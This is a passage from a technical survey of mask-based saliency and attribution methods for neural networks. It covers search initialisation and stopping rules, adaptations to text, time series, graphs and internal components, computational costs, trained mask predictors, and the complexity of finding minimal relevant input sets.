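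*A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) addresses the same problem with 64 irregular regions per image. The usual search without gradients is greedy, repeatedly adding the region that raises the score most. For x₁x₂, the two features together score 1 but each alone scores 0, so a greedy search ranks neither above an irrelevant region.

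Gu and colleagues propose two better ways to start the search. One, CoPAIR, merges neighbouring regions into a few large groups and tests the most promising groups in pairs. Merging 64 regions into eight groups reduces the number of possible pairs from 2,016 to 28. CoPAIR then takes the best candidate, releases the regions that contribute little, and continues with a greedy search.

TRACE searches for the best mask with exactly k regions. It draws random masks of that size, keeps the highest-scoring ones, and makes the regions that appear often in them more likely to be drawn in the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, it returns the best mask it has drawn. Because it scores whole combinations, it can find two regions that are useful only together, if some random mask contains both. Gu and colleagues don't claim that the result is the best possible mask.

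In one example, where a model that answers questions about images wrongly answered "yes", greedy search alone ordered the regions with an insertion score of 0.772, and starting from TRACE's mask raised the score to 0.889. We should expect TRACE and CoPAIR to get good insertion scores, because they optimise much the same quantity that the score measures. The comparison with plain greedy search is fairer because greedy search optimises it too. Someone with access to gradients could also start an ordinary mask search from a TRACE mask instead of the centred disc.

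### When to stop

Most searches run for a fixed number of rounds: 300 for Fong and Vedaldi, 1,600 per area for extremal perturbations, and 2,000 for the SEAMS masks of Trędowicz and colleagues. A round takes more computation in some methods than in others. I-GOS converged after 13 rounds on average, but each round uses 20 gradients, so it computed about 260 gradients, plus the trial steps. A fixed count is easy to reproduce, but it doesn't show whether the search had converged.

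Another rule is to stop when the loss levels off. Karimzadeh and colleagues end the search once the loss has failed to decrease for a set number of consecutive rounds, and every run on ten test images ended this way. However, a search stuck at (1, 1) in the two-feature example also has a level loss, so the rule would end it with a blank mask. Stopping early can also cut a schedule short. The sharpness of the contour's edge rises from 1 to 100 over the planned length of the search, so a search planned for 5,000 rounds but stopped after 1,000 reaches a sharpness of only about 10.

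The third option is to stop at a target score. MP2 stops when the class probability reaches chance level, which is 0.001 for ImageNet and 0.003 for Places365, a dataset of scenes. The result is easy to interpret because the mask is the first on the search's path that reduces the class probability to chance. But on the many images where even a full blur leaves the probability well above chance, MP2 with a blur would never reach the target and would remove every cell. It is safer to measure the score of the fully removed image first and set the target 99% of the way from the original score to that one. In extremal perturbations, every run lasts the full 1,600 rounds, and the target is used only to choose among the six finished masks.

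### A working recipe

For a deletion mask on an ImageNet classifier, the published settings suggest the following procedure:

1. Blur the entire image and run the model. If the class probability isn't close to 0, use a stronger blur. If the original probability is below 0.01, expect the search to fail.
2. Use a 28 by 28 mask, with every value at 1. If the first rounds change nothing, switch to the smallest centred disc that suppresses the score by 99%.
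3. Average the gradient over 20 scaled masks, adding new noise to the image each time.
4. Set the area weight to 1 and the smoothness weight to 20, with both penalties averaged over the mask. These were the best settings for I-GOS on VGG19.
5. Choose each step by line search with β = 0.0001, beginning from a long step.
6. Stop when the loss levels off, or after 20 rounds.
7. Compare the final loss with the losses of two trivial masks, all ones and all zeros. If either trivial mask does better, the search has failed.
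8. Repeat from an off-centre start and keep the mask with the lower loss.

*Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, the code for both methods from GitHub users Lawsonty, khorrams and mingqiJ, includes an example command for iGOS++ with Nesterov steps on VGG19. It uses a 224 by 224 mask, an area weight of 10, a smoothness weight of 20, 20 scaled masks, 20 rounds and a step size of 1,000. The command for Mask R-CNN uses an area weight of 0.1, a step size of 10, five scaled masks and five rounds. The area weight and step size each differ by a factor of 100, so anyone who moves to a new model should expect to tune both again.

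## Adapting the method to text, time series, graphs and units inside a network

Much of the method above depends on the input being an image. A program can blur a pixel by degrees, and a smooth mask makes sense because neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object. In text, a word has no blurred version, and a word that reverses a sentence's meaning may be surrounded by words that hardly matter.

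A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a mask can fade that embedding towards a replacement. In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020) object to using all zeros as the replacement, because this assumes that a zero vector carries no information. Time series have a similar problem, since a blood pressure of zero is not neutral. Removing an edge from a graph needs no replacement value, but it changes the structure, so a molecule that loses a bond becomes a different molecule. Sarpong and Commey accordingly treat the replacement as a choice to make for each kind of input, such as a blurred copy for an image or a paraphrase for a sentence.

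### Learning a yes-or-no mask

Masks for words and edges are usually meant to contain only zeros and ones. A 25-word sentence has over 33 million such masks, usually too many to test one by one, and gradient descent can't search them directly because it has to pass through values between 0 and 1. The usual solution is to search over each word's probability of being kept, as FIDO does for the cells of an image. The search maximises the average score over masks drawn with these probabilities, minus a penalty on the expected number of words kept, which is the sum of the probabilities.

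Suppose a classifier scores how positive the sentence "not a bad film" is. The score is 0.9 when "not" and "bad" are both visible, 0.1 with only "bad", 0.4 with only "not" and 0.5 with neither, while "a" and "film" have no effect. Each word's mask probability starts at 0.5, and the penalty is 0.1 per expected word.

| | not | a | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the average score | 0.35 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
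| Slope after the penalty | 0.25 | −0.10 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

Showing "not" adds 0.8 to the score if "bad" is visible and subtracts 0.1 if it isn't, which averages to 0.35. The first steps therefore raise the probability of "not" and lower those of the other three words. But "bad" becomes more useful as "not" becomes more likely, and its probability starts to rise once that of "not" passes about 0.56. The search ends with "not" and "bad" at 1 and the others at 0, for a total of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

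A longer sentence has too many possible masks to average over, so the program draws masks at random. Like FIDO, it then has to deal with the lack of a gradient through those random draws. REINFORCE does this by making the choices in high-scoring draws more likely, but its estimates are noisy. Another option is a smooth approximation such as the Gumbel or "concrete" trick, which adds random noise to an adjustable number and passes the result through a steep S-shaped curve. The output never reaches exactly 0, however, and De Cao and colleagues point out that even a tiny value above 0 may leak information about the word.

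The hard concrete distribution, which Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) introduced in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization*, solves this by stretching the range and clipping it. With the settings of De Cao and colleagues, a draw for one word works as follows:

1. Draw u evenly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((log u − log(1 − u) + a) / 0.2), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) and a is the number that the search adjusts.
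3. Stretch s to run from −0.2 to 1, with t = 1.2s − 0.2.
4. Set the mask value to t, or to 0 if t is negative.

The probability of a value above 0 is sigmoid(a + 0.32), so the penalty needs no sampling. With a = −0.32 for every word, each has a probability of 0.5, and one draw might be:

| | not | a | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| s | 0.995 | 0.003 | 0.353 | 0.000 |
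| t | 0.99 | −0.20 | 0.22 | −0.20 |
| Mask value | 0.99 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |

The classifier receives "not" almost in full, "bad" at about a fifth of its strength, and the replacement in place of the other two words. In this draw, the score's gradient reaches only "not" and "bad" because clipping blocks it for the other two, but it will reach them in other draws.

De Cao and colleagues compared this relaxation and REINFORCE with an exhaustive search, using a small sentiment classifier and sentences of up to 25 words. The relaxation found the best possible mask for 33% of the sentences, compared with 9% for REINFORCE, but still missed it for most of them.

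### DiffMask and hindsight

Even the best possible mask can remove inputs that the model used, because the model can sometimes give the same answer without them. De Cao and colleagues call this hindsight bias. They trained a network to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. The smallest sufficient input is always a single digit, since a lone 8 is enough for the answer "more 8s", but the network must have counted both 8s and 1s to get nearly every list right. In a reading test, BERT, a language model from 2018, had to find where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. Exhaustive search for the best mask kept little except the answer and dropped the question.

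Their method, DiffMask, restricts what the mask can depend on. They train a small network for every layer of the model instead of searching for a new mask for each sentence. Each network takes the hidden states, the vectors that the model has computed for each token up to that layer, and predicts whether to keep or drop each token. A token is dropped if any of the networks drops it. They train these networks, and a vector that replaces dropped tokens, on the whole dataset to keep as few tokens as possible while the change in the model's output stays within a limit. The weight on this limit is adjusted during training, so they choose an acceptable change in the output instead of a penalty weight.

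On the digit task, DiffMask keeps every digit when it has access only to the embeddings. After the next layer, which combines each digit with the question, it keeps only the 8s and 1s. On the Broncos question, DiffMask drops a hotel irrelevant to the answer only after 13 to 16 of BERT's 24 layers.

The single 8 is sufficient, like the one strawberry in the basket, so selecting it isn't a mistake. DiffMask instead measures how early the model's hidden states contain enough information to rule a token out. This comes closer to describing the model's processing, but a trained network may be able to extract information from a layer where BERT itself doesn't use it.

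When DiffMask hid 46.3% of the tokens from a 12-layer BERT that classifies sentiment, the F1 score, which measures accuracy against human labels, went from 37.9% to 38.3%. The hidden tokens therefore weren't needed for accuracy overall, though individual predictions could have changed while F1 stayed level.

Training on many sentences also keeps the replacement from overfitting to one of them. When De Cao and colleagues fitted the mask and the replacement to a single sentence, the search masked every hidden state in every layer. The replacement had adapted to that sentence, so none of the original states were necessary.

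### Large language models and vision-language models

BERT was trained to fill in words hidden behind a special mask token, so that token is a natural way to represent a missing word. Most large language models are trained to predict the next token and never see a mask token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that these models also never learned to treat zero embeddings or padding tokens as missing information. The paper's own model is trained to fill in masked tokens at every position, so it learns to treat the mask token as missing information.

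Even that token may not be neutral. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) added 50 mask tokens to the inputs of language models trained in this way and found that the gradients of the answer were markedly larger for the added tokens than for the real words. A saliency mask that hides most of a long prompt would insert many of these tokens.

Three papers from 2026 trace a language model's output to its prompt without optimising a mask. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* uses integrated gradients. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* uses the model's own token probabilities to calculate how much each prompt token raises the probability of the response. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* uses AttnLRP, which passes relevance backwards through the layers, partly because it is fast.

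The method is easier to adapt to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, because the mask can stay on the picture. The score is harder to define, because the output is a sentence and much of it doesn't depend on the picture. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) give the example of an answer that names Leonardo da Vinci as a painter. Blurring the picture hardly affects the probability of "was", or of "Vinci" once "Leonardo da" is there. They therefore take the log of the ratio between each token's probability with the original picture and with the blurred one. A token whose probability falls from 0.6 to 0.03 has a log ratio of 3.0, while one that falls from 0.99 to 0.98 has a log ratio of 0.01. The score is the total log-probability of the tokens whose log ratio exceeds a threshold, excluding the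 first token of the answer.

Xing and colleagues then run a simplified iGOS++ with one mask for both deletion and insertion. An extra penalty that fades during the search makes the problem closer to convex at the start, to avoid poor local optima. They tested it on open models from 2023 and 2024. For LLaVA-1.5 on MMVP, a set of questions about images that are hard to tell apart, the results were:

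| | Optimised mask | IIA | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | 0.366 | 0.401 | 0.679 |
| Insertion score | 0.811 | 0.805 | 0.441 |

IIA, which combines gradients from several layers, came close to the mask here, but on the newer LLaVA-OneVision its insertion score was much lower, at 0.551 compared with 0.778 for the mask. The mask again has an advantage because it is optimised for nearly the same quantity that the test measures.

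Blurring the whole picture, the first step of the recipe above, also shows whether the model's answer depends on the picture. For 25.3% of the MMVP questions, the blur lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30%, so there was little for an image mask to explain. Xing and colleagues kept only the questions on which the picture clearly mattered to every model, which left 35% of MMVP.

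They also sorted 100 examples by hand and found correct answers for which the mask marked seemingly irrelevant regions, including in counting questions. The model may have guessed well or used context that a person wouldn't, or the search may have found a poor mask. Making the edit and running the model again would help to rule out a poor mask.

### Time series

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduces Dynamask, the adaptation closest to the image method. Its mask has one value per feature per time step. To remove a measurement, Dynamask replaces it with an average of the same feature at nearby times, or with a blur along the time axis. A version for forecasting averages only past values. The search uses the area loss of Fong and colleagues, with an optional penalty on jumps in the mask over time. Dynamask then picks the smallest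 mask area that reproduces the prediction closely enough.

They tested Dynamask on simulated series with 200 steps and three features, where exactly one feature determines the label at each step. Dynamask marked 32% of the inputs as important, close to the true share of one third, while integrated gradients marked 87%. Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, repeated the experiment and got very different results, which he attributes to problems in the original Dynamask code. Precision below is the share of marked inputs that are important, and recall is the share of important inputs that are marked, both averaged over thresholds.

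| | Precision, 2021 | Recall, 2021 | Precision, 2023 | Recall, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.45 |
| Dynamask | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Enguehard's method | – | – | 0.89 | 0.78 |

The ranking of integrated gradients and Dynamask reversed on both measures, so the 2021 comparison is poor evidence that Dynamask is more selective.

Enguehard objects that Dynamask's local averages ignore long-range patterns. If a series spikes at regular intervals, flattening one spike makes the series unusual, and the gap itself may change the model's output. He therefore generates the replacement values with a small recurrent network, which reads the series step by step and is trained together with the mask. This network could simply copy the input, which would preserve the prediction even if the mask were zero everywhere. A penalty on the size of the replacement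 values prevents this. When he cut the penalty's weight from 1 to 0.1, recall fell from 0.75 to 0.08.

A replacement that restores a regular spike has the same weakness as image inpainters, because it hides the model's reliance on anything that can be predicted from the rest of the input. *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations* (2024) argues that learned replacements, including Enguehard's, may still be unrealistic or fail to represent a different outcome. Its method pulls replacements towards real examples from another group.

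The learned replacement may also matter less than Enguehard suggests. He explained a network that predicts deaths in intensive care from 48 hours of measurements, then set to zero the 20% of measurements that each method ranked highest. The cross-entropy between the old and new predictions, which is higher when the predictions change more, was 0.106 for Dynamask and 0.318 for his method. But a version of his method that used zeros instead of the learned replacement reached 0.305. The data were normalised, so zero was the average over all patients, whereas Dynamask's replacement stays close to the patient's own values, which leaves much of the information in place. Most of the improvement over Dynamask therefore seems to come from using zero as the replacement, or from other differences between the two searches.

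The masks gave the most weight to the last hours of the record. Enguehard checked this finding directly by masking the last 12 hours, and the network no longer predicted death for any of the patients it had flagged.

### Graphs

A graph neural network computes a vector for each node by collecting messages from the node's neighbours. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) gives every edge a mask value between 0 and 1 that scales the connection. The search maximises the log-probability of the predicted class. One penalty limits the sum of the mask values, and an entropy penalty pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The program then deletes the edges with low values, leaving a small subgraph.

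A second mask selects node features. Zero can be a meaningful feature value, just as black can be a meaningful pixel value, so Ying and colleagues replace masked features with values drawn from the data rather than with zeros.

The hard concrete method samples graphs, but GNNExplainer runs the network once on a graph with fractional edges instead of averaging over many graphs with whole edges. Ying and colleagues justify this with an inequality that requires the objective to be convex, and they acknowledge that it isn't. In the two-feature example min(1, x₁ + x₂), if two edges each have a mask value of 0.5, the fractional graph scores 1, but graphs that include each edge half the time score only 0.75 on average. If the final threshold then deletes both edges, the score drops to 0. Running the network once more on the finished subgraph would reveal this drop.

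For their main test, Ying and colleagues planted small patterns in random graphs, such as 80 houses of five nodes each, and trained networks to recognise each node's position in its pattern. GNNExplainer identified the planted edges 17.1% more accurately than the alternatives on average, and up to 43.0% more accurately for 3 by 3 grids attached to a tree. The only alternatives tested were a plain gradient and attention weights. The planted pattern also determines the correct labels, but the network might not use all of it. For example, it might recognise the top of a house from three of its edges. In graphs of real molecules, the explanations for mutagenic compounds included carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already knew to be mutagenic.

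### Channels and subnetworks

A mask can also cover parts of the model. Fong and colleagues applied theirs to a middle layer of GoogLeNet that has 528 channels, or feature maps, of 14 by 14 values each. The mask multiplies all the values in a channel by a single number. Channels have no natural neighbours, so the mask is not smoothed, but the area loss is the same except that it applies to the number of channels instead of pixels. They optimised masks of 21 sizes, from 1 to 528 channels, using 300 rounds for each. In their example, 25 channels, or about 5%, were enough to match the original class score.

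The result is a list of channel numbers, which readers can't interpret on its own. Fong and colleagues therefore generated an image that strongly activates the selected channels and compared it with one generated from all the channels. The selected channels encode the features that remain clear in the first image. They also averaged the masks over all validation images of a class to find the most important channel for that class, and the images generated from such channels looked highly specific to the class.

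An input mask shows where the evidence is, whereas a channel mask shows which of the network's internal features carry it. The two can differ sharply. In the sentiment version of BERT, DiffMask could remove the input tokens that mark the start and end of a sentence without affecting the prediction. But when De Cao and colleagues masked hidden states instead, the states at those positions were the most important. They suggest that BERT uses these positions to collect information from the rest of the sentence.

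For language models, researchers use masks to find a subnetwork, or circuit, that is enough to perform a task. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) masks attention heads (which move information between tokens), neurons, or the connections between components. It gives each removed component the value it had when the model ran on a second prompt. To explain "5 + 2 =", for instance, one could use "5 + 3 =" as the second prompt. The score is then the logit of 7 minus the logit of 8, so the mask identifies the components that carry the difference between the two prompts.

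Earlier methods of this kind train a separate mask for each size. Arora and colleagues instead learn one score per component and draw a random budget k at every step. Each mask value is the sigmoid of the component's score plus a shared constant, chosen so that the mask values sum to k. With scores of (2, 1, −1, −2) and a budget of 2, the constant is 0 and the mask is (0.88, 0.73, 0.27, 0.12). With a budget of 1, the constant is about −1.7 and the mask is (0.58, 0.33, 0.06, 0.02). A larger budget raises every component's value without changing their order, so the scores give a single ordering for all sizes, much like the pixel ranking of Singh and Namboodiri.

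On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four language models of up to 8 billion parameters, the method scored 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best method. The benchmark measures how much of the full model's logit difference a subnetwork recovers, averaged over subnetwork sizes, so a score well above 1 means the subnetworks favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does. They are sufficient to produce the right answer, but they exaggerate the model's preference for it, as preservation masks can when the objective rewards any increase in the score. Arora and colleagues recognise this flaw and add a measure of how often the subnetwork favours the right answer, with more weight on small subnetworks. On that measure, their method was ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the type of component.

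These masks summarise a dataset of prompts, so they explain how a model performs a task rather than why it gave a particular answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the same two attention heads ranked highly for subtraction, addition and a task about months. Masks over the prompts could show which digits or month names mattered in each case, but not that the model uses the same components for all three tasks.

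## What a mask costs to compute

Running the model takes up almost all of the computation in a mask search. Even at full resolution, a mask for a 224 by 224 image has only 50,176 values, and updating them takes far less arithmetic than one pass through a network with millions of weights. The number of passes is a sensible first measure, because running time also depends on the hardware and the program.

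### Passes through the model

A forward pass computes the score, and a backward pass computes its gradient. When the model's weights stay fixed, the backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so a gradient costs about as much as two forward passes. For one class in one image, the methods need:

| Method | Steps | Images per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 gradient |
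| Fong and Vedaldi's search | 300 | 1 | 300 gradients |
| I-GOS | about 13 | 20 | 260 gradients, plus line search |
| Extremal contours | about 1,000 | 2 | about 2,000 gradients |
| Extremal perturbations | 1,600 for each of six areas | 1 | 9,600 gradients |
| RISE, on ResNet-50 | – | – | 8,000 forward passes |

Fong and Vedaldi contrast their 300 steps with 5,000 altered images for LIME. The difference in computation is smaller than that, because LIME needs no backward passes and its software uses 1,000 altered images by default, which is about as much work as 500 gradients. Fong and Vedaldi's search also needs up to 36 forward passes to find its starting disc.

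I-GOS takes 23 times fewer steps than Fong and Vedaldi's search but computes only 13% fewer gradients, because each step averages 20 of them. The line search could easily cancel out that reduction of 40 gradients. Trying ten step lengths at each step, for example, would add 130 forward passes, which take about as much computation as 65 gradients.

A search with fewer steps can still finish sooner. Steps have to run in order because each depends on the one before, but the 20 gradients within an I-GOS step are independent. A graphics card can process them as a batch, which usually takes much less time than 20 separate passes.

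The six searches for extremal perturbations are also independent, so they can run in parallel to save time. Running them one at a time from the smallest area, and stopping at the first mask that matches the original score, saves computation instead. Since most extremal areas are 20% or less, this would usually take at most three searches, or 4,800 steps.

Fong and colleagues used 6,300 steps in all to search for channel masks. But each step needs less computation than a step for an image mask, because the program can compute the layers below the channel mask once and then run only the layers above it.

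### Running times

Qi and colleagues timed five methods on a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017. The classifier was ResNet-50, and the times are averages in seconds over 5,000 ImageNet images:

| Mask resolution | 224 × 224 | 28 × 28 | 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's search | 17.03 | 14.66 | 14.24 |
| I-GOS | 6.07 | 5.70 | 5.62 |
| RISE | 61.77 | – | – |
| Integrated gradients | under 1 | – | – |
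| Grad-CAM | – | – | under 1 |

A 7 by 7 mask has about a thousandth as many values as a 224 by 224 mask, but it reduced computing time by only 16% for the older search and 7% for I-GOS.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the older search, because Qi and colleagues let it run for up to 500 steps instead of the original 300. If it used all 500, 300 steps at 28 by 28 would have taken about 8.8 seconds, and I-GOS would be about 1.5 times as fast rather than 2.6 times.

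Qi and colleagues also write that occlusion with a sliding patch usually takes hours for one image. That estimate seems too high for their set-up. RISE took 61.77 seconds for 8,000 forward passes, or about 8 milliseconds each. At that rate, centring a patch on each of the 50,176 pixels in turn would take about six and a half minutes. Most users move the patch several pixels at a time, which takes less time.

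Karimzadeh and colleagues published newer times in 2025, from ten images on an RTX 3090:

| | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ (a variant of Grad-CAM) | 0.020 ± 0.003 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.099 ± 0.005 |
| Smooth mask of Fong and colleagues | 6.08 ± 0.04 |
| Extremal contour | 8.6 ± 2.5 |

Integrated gradients took only five times as long as Grad-CAM++, although it normally needs at least 20 gradients. Computing the gradients in batches could explain this. The contour search took longer than the smooth mask, even though it has only 13 parameters. Its times vary more from image to image because it stops when the loss levels off.

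The 6.08 seconds measured for the smooth mask are probably the time for one area. The contour search took about 8 milliseconds for a step with two masked images, or 4 milliseconds per image. At that rate, 1,600 steps with one masked image each would take 6.4 seconds, close to the measured time. The measurement almost certainly doesn't cover six separate searches, because each of their 9,600 steps would have taken only 0.6 milliseconds. Searching six areas in a row would take about 36 seconds.

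These times are for image networks that are small by current standards. The simplest way to estimate the time for a larger model is to time one gradient and multiply by the number the method needs. If a gradient takes one second, Fong and Vedaldi's search takes five minutes, I-GOS takes a little over four minutes plus its line search, and extremal perturbations take two hours and 40 minutes. Batching helps less with a large model, because one image may already fill the card.

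Another way to reduce compute is to shorten the search. With four scores in the objective, the published iGOS++ settings add up to about 1,600 gradients for VGG19 but only about 100 for Mask R-CNN. A shorter search is less likely to converge, so it is worth comparing its final loss with that of a longer run on a few images.

### Explaining a whole dataset

The ImageNet validation set has 50,000 images. At the measured speeds, explaining one class in each image on a single card would take:

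| Method | Card | Time for 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | RTX 3090 | 17 minutes |
| Integrated gradients | RTX 3090 | 1.4 hours |
| Smooth mask, one area | RTX 3090 | 3.5 days |
| Extremal contour | RTX 3090 | 5 days |
| Smooth mask, six areas in a row | RTX 3090 | 21 days |
| I-GOS, 224 × 224 | GTX 1080 Ti | 3.5 days |
| Fong and Vedaldi's search, 224 × 224 | GTX 1080 Ti | 10 days |
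| RISE | GTX 1080 Ti | 36 days |

I-GOS and the smooth mask take the same time here only by coincidence, as the RTX 3090 is a much faster card.

Running I-GOS five times per image, to check whether the mask changes between runs, would take 17.6 days. The images can be processed independently, so ten cards would finish in under two days, but the total computation would be the same.

To test whether their masks point to the right object, Fong and colleagues ran the search for four mask areas and averaged the accuracy over three runs. This took 19,200 steps for every object class in every image. One of their two test collections, from COCO, has about 50,000 images, so testing each network on it took at least 960 million steps.

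Six seconds or even a minute is no obstacle to explaining one puzzling prediction, but the time matters for someone who wants to explain a whole dataset, compare many versions of a model or show explanations for live video.

### Memory and access to gradients

A forward pass can discard each layer's output as soon as the next layer has used it. A backward pass needs those outputs, so a mask search has to keep them in memory. A batch of 20 masked images therefore needs about 20 times as much space as one. If the GPU runs out of memory, the program can process the 20 images in smaller groups and add up the gradients, which gives the same result more slowly. It should also switch off gradients for the model's weights, since the search never changes them.

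Some searches use a little extra memory to save time. Fong and colleagues store a stack of increasingly blurred copies of the image and interpolate between them, instead of recomputing their variable blur at every step. Karimzadeh and colleagues compute their blurred background and the embedding of the original image once, before the search.

RISE needs no backward pass, but Qi and colleagues describe it as heavy on memory because it generates thousands of masks at once. Storing 8,000 masks of 224 by 224 values takes about 1.6 gigabytes at four bytes per value. Generating the masks in batches can avoid most of that memory use.

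A mask search takes far more computation when only the model's outputs are available. With access to gradients, backpropagation computes them for all 784 values of a 28 by 28 mask in one backward pass. Without them, one would have to change each value slightly and run the model again, which takes 785 forward passes per step and 235,500 for 300 steps. At the speed of RISE on the GTX 1080 Ti, that would take about half an hour per image, 29 times as long as RISE itself.

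A contour would be more practical here. It has 13 parameters, so each step needs only 14 evaluations of the objective, or 28 forward passes. A thousand steps would take 28,000 passes, three and a half times as many as RISE.

### Training a network to predict the mask

A mask predictor is a second network that takes an image and outputs a mask in one pass. Its training objective can be the same as in a search, but gradient descent adjusts the predictor's weights over many images instead of adjusting one mask for one image. DiffMask, in the previous section, applies this idea to text.

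Piotr Dabkowski and Yarin Gal built an early predictor for images in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. It starts with a ResNet-50 that already recognises ImageNet classes and keeps its weights fixed. The user names a class, and a filter weakens the parts of the feature map that don't match it. Further layers then build a mask of 56 by 56 values, which the program enlarges fourfold.

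They trained a separate predictor for each of three classifiers, using 250,000 images for each. The objective combines preservation and deletion, and penalises the mask's area and roughness. They replaced the removed parts of the image with a blurred copy half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so that the predictor would not adapt to one replacement.

The finished predictor produces more than 100 masks per second on a graphics card described as standard. At that rate, explaining 50,000 images would take about eight minutes. The predictor also no longer needs the classifier, so producing a mask requires neither gradients nor scores from it.

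The computation used in training counts against this saving. Each training image requires two gradients from the classifier, one with the marked region visible and one with it missing. A single pass through 250,000 images takes 500,000 gradients, as many as Fong and Vedaldi's search uses on about 1,700 images. This total excludes the computation needed to update the predictor itself.

*Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability* (Phang, Park and Geras, 2020) trained its final predictors for 12 epochs, or 12 passes through ImageNet's roughly 1.25 million training images. With a fixed classifier, this takes about 30 million gradients, twice as many as Fong and Vedaldi's search would need for all 50,000 validation images. A predictor trained this long saves computation only after about 100,000 images, though it produces each mask much faster than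 the search does.

Phang and colleagues found that much less training gives nearly as low a localisation error:

| Training | Localisation error |
|---|---|
| 12 epochs on all images | 35.8% |
| One epoch on all images | 37.8% |
| Ten images per class, as many steps as one epoch | 38.5% |

The variety of classes mattered more than the number of images. Ten images from each of 1,000 classes gave a lower error than 125 images from each of 100 classes.

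Phang and colleagues conclude that predictors can be trained with few resources. However, using ten images per class reduces the amount of data but not the number of steps, which could still be as high as in a full epoch. The results in the table also come from a predictor that they trained against a changing pool of classifiers. They say that such a predictor finds regions useful to any classifier of this kind and may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one. Their predictor for a single fixed classifier had an error of 39.7% after full training.

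### What the predictor loses

Dabkowski and Gal report a localisation error of 36.9% on GoogLeNet for their predicted masks, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's, which are found by search. The two methods also use different objectives, so the lower error may not be due to predicting the mask. Fong and Vedaldi's masks only had to remove enough of the image to destroy the classifier's output, while Dabkowski and Gal's also had to keep enough to preserve it. A fairer test would give both methods the same objective and compare the values they reach on the same images.

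Dabkowski and Gal argue that a search overfits its mask to one image, whereas a predictor captures the classifier's general behaviour. This helps prevent adversarial masks, because a predictor is unlikely to learn a pattern that works on only one image when training on thousands. But someone who wants to explain a particular prediction may need to know what is unusual about that image. If a classifier normally recognises wolves by their faces but relied on snow in one photograph, a predictor might mark the face anyway.

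The design of this predictor increases that risk. Its ResNet-50 is separate from the classifier it explains, so it has no access to what the classifier computed for the image. Dabkowski and Gal found that the predictors for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 produced very similar masks. This may be because the two classifiers rely on the same regions, or because both predictors start from the same network. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that a predictor might have its own biases. They also trained one from scratch on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images, and still got clear masks, so the method doesn't depend on a pretrained network.

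The predictor may also fail to explain the classifier's wrong predictions. Early in training, it marked the main object whatever class was requested. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by requesting a class that wasn't in the picture 30% of the time and penalising any marked area in those cases. This trains the predictor to return an empty mask for an absent class, regardless of the classifier's score. If the classifier labels a husky as a wolf, the predictor may then return little or nothing for "wolf", even though the user wants to understand that prediction.

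Phang and colleagues' predictor avoids the first of these problems by taking the classifier's feature maps as input. For a fixed classifier, the two latest of the five layers they tried gave a localisation error of 36.1% on their development images, while the earliest layer alone gave 48.2%. The predictor can be small because most of the computation happens in a forward pass that the classifier has to run anyway.

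Newer predictors also attach to the model they explain. *Finding NEM-U* (Møller, Igel and colleagues, 2024) takes a fixed model that turns images into embeddings and adds a network that computes the mask in parallel with the embedding. *NEMt* (Møller, Amiri and colleagues, 2025) extends this to explanations of a chosen label for medical images such as chest X-rays, and reports generating explanations several hundred times faster than the methods it was compared with. Karimzadeh and colleagues object that the smoothing in neural explanation masks reduces fidelity.

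Med-CAM, which Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2026) also designed for medical images, trains a segmentation network from scratch to mark the minimal evidence for a classifier's decision. The trained network can then mark this evidence in images it was not trained on.

Any predictor must be retrained when the classifier changes, and it can leak the label through the shape of its mask, which is a problem for tests of faithfulness. Checking the mask for a single image takes only two forward passes, one to measure the score with the marked region alone and one with that region removed. If the mask fails, the user can run a search for that image, perhaps starting from the predicted mask.

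### Why a guarantee costs so much more

None of these methods guarantees the smallest possible mask, because of the hardness result that Macdonald and colleagues cite for sufficient sets. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues, 2019) gives the full proof.

They consider models whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. Keep some inputs at their actual values and set each of the others by tossing a fair coin. The kept inputs form a δ-relevant set if the output stays the same with probability at least δ. One of their examples is the function "(x₁ and x₂) or not x₃". At the input (1, 1, 1), its output is 1, and keeping different inputs gives:

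| Inputs kept | None | x₁ | x₃ | x₁ and x₃ | x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the output stays 1 | 0.625 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |

For δ = 0.9, the smallest relevant set is x₁ and x₂. Keeping x₃ makes the output less certain, so adding inputs doesn't always help.

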